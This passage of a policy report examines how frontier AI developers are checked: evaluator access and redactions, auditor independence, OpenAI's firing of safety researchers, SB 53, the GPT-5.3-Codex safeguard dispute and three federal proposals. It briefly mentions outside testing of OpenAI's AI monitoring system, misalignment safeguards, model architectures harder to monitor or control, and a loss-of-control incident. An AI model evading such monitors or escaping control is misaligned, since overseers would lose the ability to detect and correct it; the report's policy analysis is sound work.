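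Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo did obtain one good term, which allows it to say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and to explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

### Why developers keep secrets

Developers worry that evaluators will take their methods to a rival. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, though this could make staff less candid. They have also discussed forbidding an evaluator to be embedded at two laboratories at once, which would make it harder for evaluators to compare companies.

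Information that reveals a danger can also be a trade secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its November conclusions about the speed of AI development. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was measuring, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, and the second would hold even if Anthropic had no interest in profit. But without that evidence, the public has to take METR's judgment on trust. The review began before METR's embedded role and was separate from it, so the redactions do not show how the newer terms will work.

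Readers of a redacted report are better off if they at least know that something is missing. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August and gave the company a 61-page report. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* explains that the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not disclose which parts OpenAI had redacted. Anthropic's later agreement with METR avoids this problem.

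AI evaluators could give the full evidence to a small group of officials without making it public, if the developers agreed or the law required it. Similarly, the nuclear industry's inspectors keep their grades from the public but can report a dangerous plant to the federal regulator.

### What financial auditors learned from Enron

Companies have hired outsiders to check their accounts for more than a century, and the arrangement has sometimes failed badly. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000, and about $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen stood to lose both fees if it upset Enron's managers. When an Andersen partner objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years.

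In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors and created a body to inspect the auditors' work. Companies still pay their own auditors, so these changes reduced the conflict of interest without removing it.

Changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally hired their own pollution auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

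By these standards, OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire looks weak as an independent check. Goodfire will mostly help OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. An accounting firm could not normally audit a company while doing that kind of work for it. The work itself is fine as long as nobody treats it as an audit.

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed a stricter system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. In an audit as they define it, outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its practices against relevant standards. They think published reports are not enough, because some details are legitimately confidential and others need an expert to interpret them.

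Their proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods designed to work even if the company tries to deceive them. OpenAI's November agreements are closest to the lowest level. METR's access at Anthropic goes further, but METR would still have trouble discovering something Anthropic was determined to hide.

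Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behavior by themselves. She wants developers to be required to fix the faults that testers find, and she wants clear ways to report failed checks to people outside the company.

### Employees who talk to outsiders

Employees may know about a broken promise long before an auditor does. But in early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, whom it had suspected of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

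OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. It said in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* that its investigation had found more than the researchers' public letter described. The researchers said OpenAI had never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and that he said talking to METR was his job.

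Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because the evidence is confidential. OpenAI may have had good reason to act, since no company can let employees decide which of its secrets to share. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the firings could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three warned of this effect on their former colleagues.

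They had also raised concerns inside OpenAI about new model architectures that might be harder to understand or control. Architecture is one of the subjects Anthropic keeps from METR. If a new architecture made a model harder to monitor, employees would know the reason, but embedded evaluators might have to discover the problem from the model's behavior.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so employees still need their employer's permission to talk to them. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level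 access*. If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation.

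## Company rules backed by law

A government can fine a developer or make it withdraw a model for breaking its own safety rule, if breaking the rule also breaks the law. An outside evaluator who finds the violation can publish the finding but has neither of these powers. Under enforced self-regulation, a company writes detailed rules for itself and the state punishes it for breaking them.

### Why companies would write the rules

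Ayres and Braithwaite thought that a company's staff understand its plants and products better than a regulator does, but that the regulator has the power to punish. A single government rule for a whole industry will fit some companies badly and may take years to change. A company can write a rule for its own equipment and propose a new one when the equipment changes. Its inspectors know where to look, and its employees may take a rule more seriously if the company chose it.

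Specific rules should also make prosecution easier. If the law requires only "reasonable care" in testing AI models, a prosecutor has to prove what a reasonable developer would have done, and the company will find experts who disagree. But when the company's own rule requires a particular test before release, the prosecutor only has to show that the company skipped it.

Braithwaite's scheme has a regulator approve each company's rules, because companies might write rules that defeat the purpose of the law. He also worried that a regulator would have too many rulebooks to read. That is a smaller problem in frontier AI, with perhaps a dozen rulebooks, though the regulator would still need staff who could understand them.

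### What the current laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has much the same requirement. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes safety duties on the developers of the most capable models, and a Code of Practice describes how to meet them. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

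| Law | Who writes the detailed rules | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The state attorney general, who can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | A state oversight office and the attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, for signers of the Code | The developer, within a code that independent experts drafted | The European Commission's AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

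The maximum European fine is much larger for a big company. A developer with €20 billion in annual revenue could owe €600 million. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and order the developer to withdraw it from the European market.

The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signers follow the Code, and that it has told them they can count on "increased trust". Signers therefore accept more detailed rules in exchange for a more predictable regulator.

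Illinois's law, SB 315, goes further than California's and New York's in checking compliance, because it requires outside audits from 2028. In the other two states, a developer can be the only one to examine whether it followed its framework, unless the attorney general investigates or an employee complains.

Two Californian bills would instead regulate the people who do the checking. Under SB 813, which was still pending in April 2026, a state commission would license private organizations to verify AI companies. Thomas explains that the incentive for companies would be some protection from liability rather than the threat of a fine. He objects that joining would be voluntary and that companies would have no direct role in setting the standards. The first objection is serious because a careless developer could stay out. The second is less serious because companies that help set a standard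 may weaken it. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency, which would also collect reports of misconduct by auditors.

None of the three state laws includes the approval step that Braithwaite considered necessary. SB 53 requires a framework to cover subjects such as how the developer sets its capability thresholds and secures its model weights. It does not specify how strict the thresholds or the security must be, so a developer can comply by writing a weak rule and following it.

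Anthropic's response to SB 53 shows how this can affect what companies promise. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed commitments stayed in Anthropic's voluntary policy. This is an understandable precaution for a company that could be fined every time it departs from the text, but the law therefore backs the weaker of the two documents. Around 2000, American websites had a similar incentive to promise little about privacy.

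### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment, or unintended behavior, for such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them. If so, the group argued, OpenAI had also broken SB 53, which requires the company to follow its framework.

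Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, points to OpenAI's safety report. OpenAI says in the introduction that it was activating the safeguards associated with high capability, but acknowledges on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both read the text and concluded that it was not ambiguous.

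OpenAI may be accurately describing what it intended. But on its reading, the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, a capability the company says it has no robust way to evaluate. This makes it hard for OpenAI to show that a model lacks the capability, or for outsiders to show otherwise. A more cautious rule would have applied the safeguards until the company could measure it.

GPT-5.3-Codex was already on the market when Gallagher wrote about the dispute, which was still unresolved. She notes that no independent body exists to settle such a disagreement before a release. California sued OpenAI in November, but that case arose from the attack on Hugging Face. Even if a court had ruled against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, the fine would have been far too small to make a large developer delay an important model.

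The case shows how vague wording can remove one of the main advantages of enforced self-regulation, which is that violations are supposed to be easy to prosecute because the company has stated exactly what it will do. Here the prosecutor would first have to persuade a court that the company's words meant something the company denied. A developer might therefore be safer under SB 53 with an unclear rule than with a clear one.

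A regulator that approved frameworks in advance could have asked OpenAI what the sentence meant before any model depended on the answer. Alternatively, a law could require courts to interpret an unclear rule against the company that wrote it, as they often do with contracts. Either change would give developers a reason to write clearly, but their rules could still be too weak.

Another dispute that month was hard to settle because of the wording of Google's safety rules and because outsiders couldn't check the evidence. Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and then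 added that it had carried out more safety evaluations before the launch. The Midas Project had to rely on Google's spokesperson for this, though an official with the power to ask for those evaluations could have checked it in an afternoon.

### An AI counterpart to FINRA

American stockbroking combines private rules with public power in another way. Every broker has to follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), so no firm can choose an easy standard for itself. FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion comes from industry fees and is nearly as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

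Thomas describes how the SEC and FINRA share the work. The SEC currently requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. Small changes to FINRA's rules take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes first need public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them, or order them to compensate customers. A firm that disagrees can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

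Thomas wants Congress to create a similar arrangement for AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would write the rules, and a new federal agency would supervise it. Each developer above certain thresholds for computing power, revenue and research spending would have to join and would get a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Membership fees would let the Forum pay market salaries, and developers would lend it researchers to help write the rules for audits.

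In his example, a developer whose model scores above a set level on a test for biological risk would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the developer released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend it and impose a fine with the force of federal law. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could go to court itself.

If the law backed company rules, developers could no longer opt out, rewrite a rule on their own when it became inconvenient, or decide for themselves whether they had complied. A careful developer would also lose less to its American rivals, because the same rules would bind them. Minor changes to tests could take effect immediately, which matters because a test can become too easy within months.

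The members would still help write the rules. FINRA does not depend much on any single broker, but an AI body with a dozen members would get about 8 percent of its fees from each on average. Every member would also have a seat on the board. Membership would be compulsory, so they could not withhold their fees, but they could agree on rules that suited all of them. Thomas proposes strong independent directors and protection for whistleblowers to counter this.

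He also argues that a small industry is easier to watch, since a fraudster like Bernie Madoff can hide among thousands of brokers. But Madoff had been chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, and people in the industry trusted him. Being well known to the regulator can protect a firm just as obscurity can, and in an industry of a dozen firms the regulator will know them all.

Demis Hassabis proposes a body with a narrower purpose, which would only test models before release. Independent experts would run it, so developers would have less influence over its standards than under Thomas' plan. However, a test before release comes too late to prevent an accident during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A body like the one Thomas proposes could also write rules for how developers run internal tests.

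Gallagher prefers to keep companies out of the rule-writing. She points out that an expert nonprofit supervised by the SEC, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply to American companies. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which government decides what outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. Thomas replies that government would have to run its own tests to know whether these bodies were doing their job, and so would duplicate their work.

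Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has said that SB 53's lack of detailed standards is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know which standards are best. That is a good argument against putting technical standards in a statute, but they could still be set by someone other than the companies that have to follow them, as accounting rules are.

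### Three plans for a federal law

By December 2026 there were three detailed plans for regulating frontier developers across the United States. OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June, members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and Dario Amodei set out five principles on 30 November.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
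| Who assesses whether a model is safe enough | A federal office, which can only recommend changes | A private verifier with a federal license, for the largest developers | A government agency or an outsider it has approved |
| Who can stop a release | The developer | The Secretary of Commerce, if a catastrophe is imminent | The authorities, if the risk is unacceptable or the model fails a safety standard |
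| Stricter state laws on the same risks | Overridden | Overridden | Mostly allowed |

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from the principle that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, protect their model weights and hire an independent auditor every year. Once it had enough staff, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

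These requirements would make it much harder for a developer to hide a bad test result. But CAISI could not block a release, so the developer would still decide whether the danger was acceptable. If a rival was about to release a similar model, the developer would face the same pressure to release as now, except that the public would know what CAISI had found.

If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would prevent a slow office from holding up the industry, but it would also let a government make the evaluations meaningless by understaffing CAISI, without repealing anything.

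Under OpenAI's blueprint, companies would have to report serious incidents "involving deployed models". The Hugging Face attack began a month later in an internal test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under its own proposal, depending on what counts as deployment. The blueprint does cover internal work through periodic assessments, in which outsiders would examine a developer's internal monitoring and its most capable internal systems.

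### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough. He compared AI models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and said that government should block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The principles he published in November add detail. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes all five:

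1. Developers must assess the risks of a frontier model before they begin training it and before they use it internally, as well as before release. They must also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or an outsider with government approval, must test models and audit developers. The authorities could stop the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
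3. Independent evaluators must have access close to an employee's.
4. Developers must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
5. Models that reach a given level of capability must meet matching standards for safety and security, or the authorities could halt their training or deployment.

This plan would take more decisions away from developers than the other two. It covers dangers that arise before release, and it would give officials the power to stop a model before any disaster was close. The waiting period also deals with competition directly, because it would apply to all American developers.

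Anthropic has begun a weaker version on its own. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research if it has judged the model safe for internal use. The shortest wait that Amodei proposes for all companies is more than four times as long, which suggests how much further he thinks a company can go when its rivals must do the same.

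The principles are only an outline, and much depends on who decides what counts as an unacceptable risk. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk assessments but does not see how to write a requirement that an unwilling company could not game. He cites Anthropic's separate document for SB 53 as an example. He also thinks Amodei should explain how testing and auditing would have "teeth", since the major laboratories already test their models and use outside testers. The power to block a model would help, if officials were willing to use it against a company that disputed their judgment.

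Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he also rejects liability as a complete solution. He would still hold companies liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had complied with the law. In June, Anthropic said that a federal law should override state laws only on the specific safety functions it covered. Amodei now goes further and wants federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to be stricter in most areas.

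### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to the scheme that Braithwaite described. Large developers would write their own frameworks, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for those frameworks. A company counts as large if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. An independent auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its framework, and neither could hold a financial interest in the other.

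An audit of this kind would not help if the framework itself was weak. The bill therefore adds another check for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, and give it access to unredacted records at any time. The verifier would lose its license if models it had approved lacked adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to adopt. This would give the verifier a reason to point out problems even though the developer hires it.

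Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. People could still disagree about how much risk to accept, but Congress would have chosen the test, and the company would no longer be the only judge of whether a model met it.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These limits would make it harder for officials to misuse the power. But they would apply only to orders that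 cite an imminent catastrophe, so an administration might still restrict a model for some other reason.

A developer that broke its framework could be fined up to $1 million per violation for each day the breach continued, which would add up to as much as $30 million per violation after a month. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so willfully would be a crime. Whether the fine for breaking the framework would exceed the profit from an early release would depend on how soon someone noticed the breach.

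The bill's definition of catastrophe requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the government would therefore receive a lot of information but could act only on large events. The Hugging Face attack would probably have counted as a loss of control, which developers would have to report. But if it threatened less than $1 billion in damage and no lives, the Secretary could not have used an emergency order to stop further tests.

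Developers could still weaken their promises. A company that made an important change to its framework would have 30 days to publish its reasons, and the new version would have to meet the minimum requirements. If those requirements did not include a duty to pause, this law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it with Trahan, a Democrat, had hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. According to her 19 November summary, the new version would allow more protective state laws to remain in force, but she had not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

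*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits about AI that helps build its successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before it ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.
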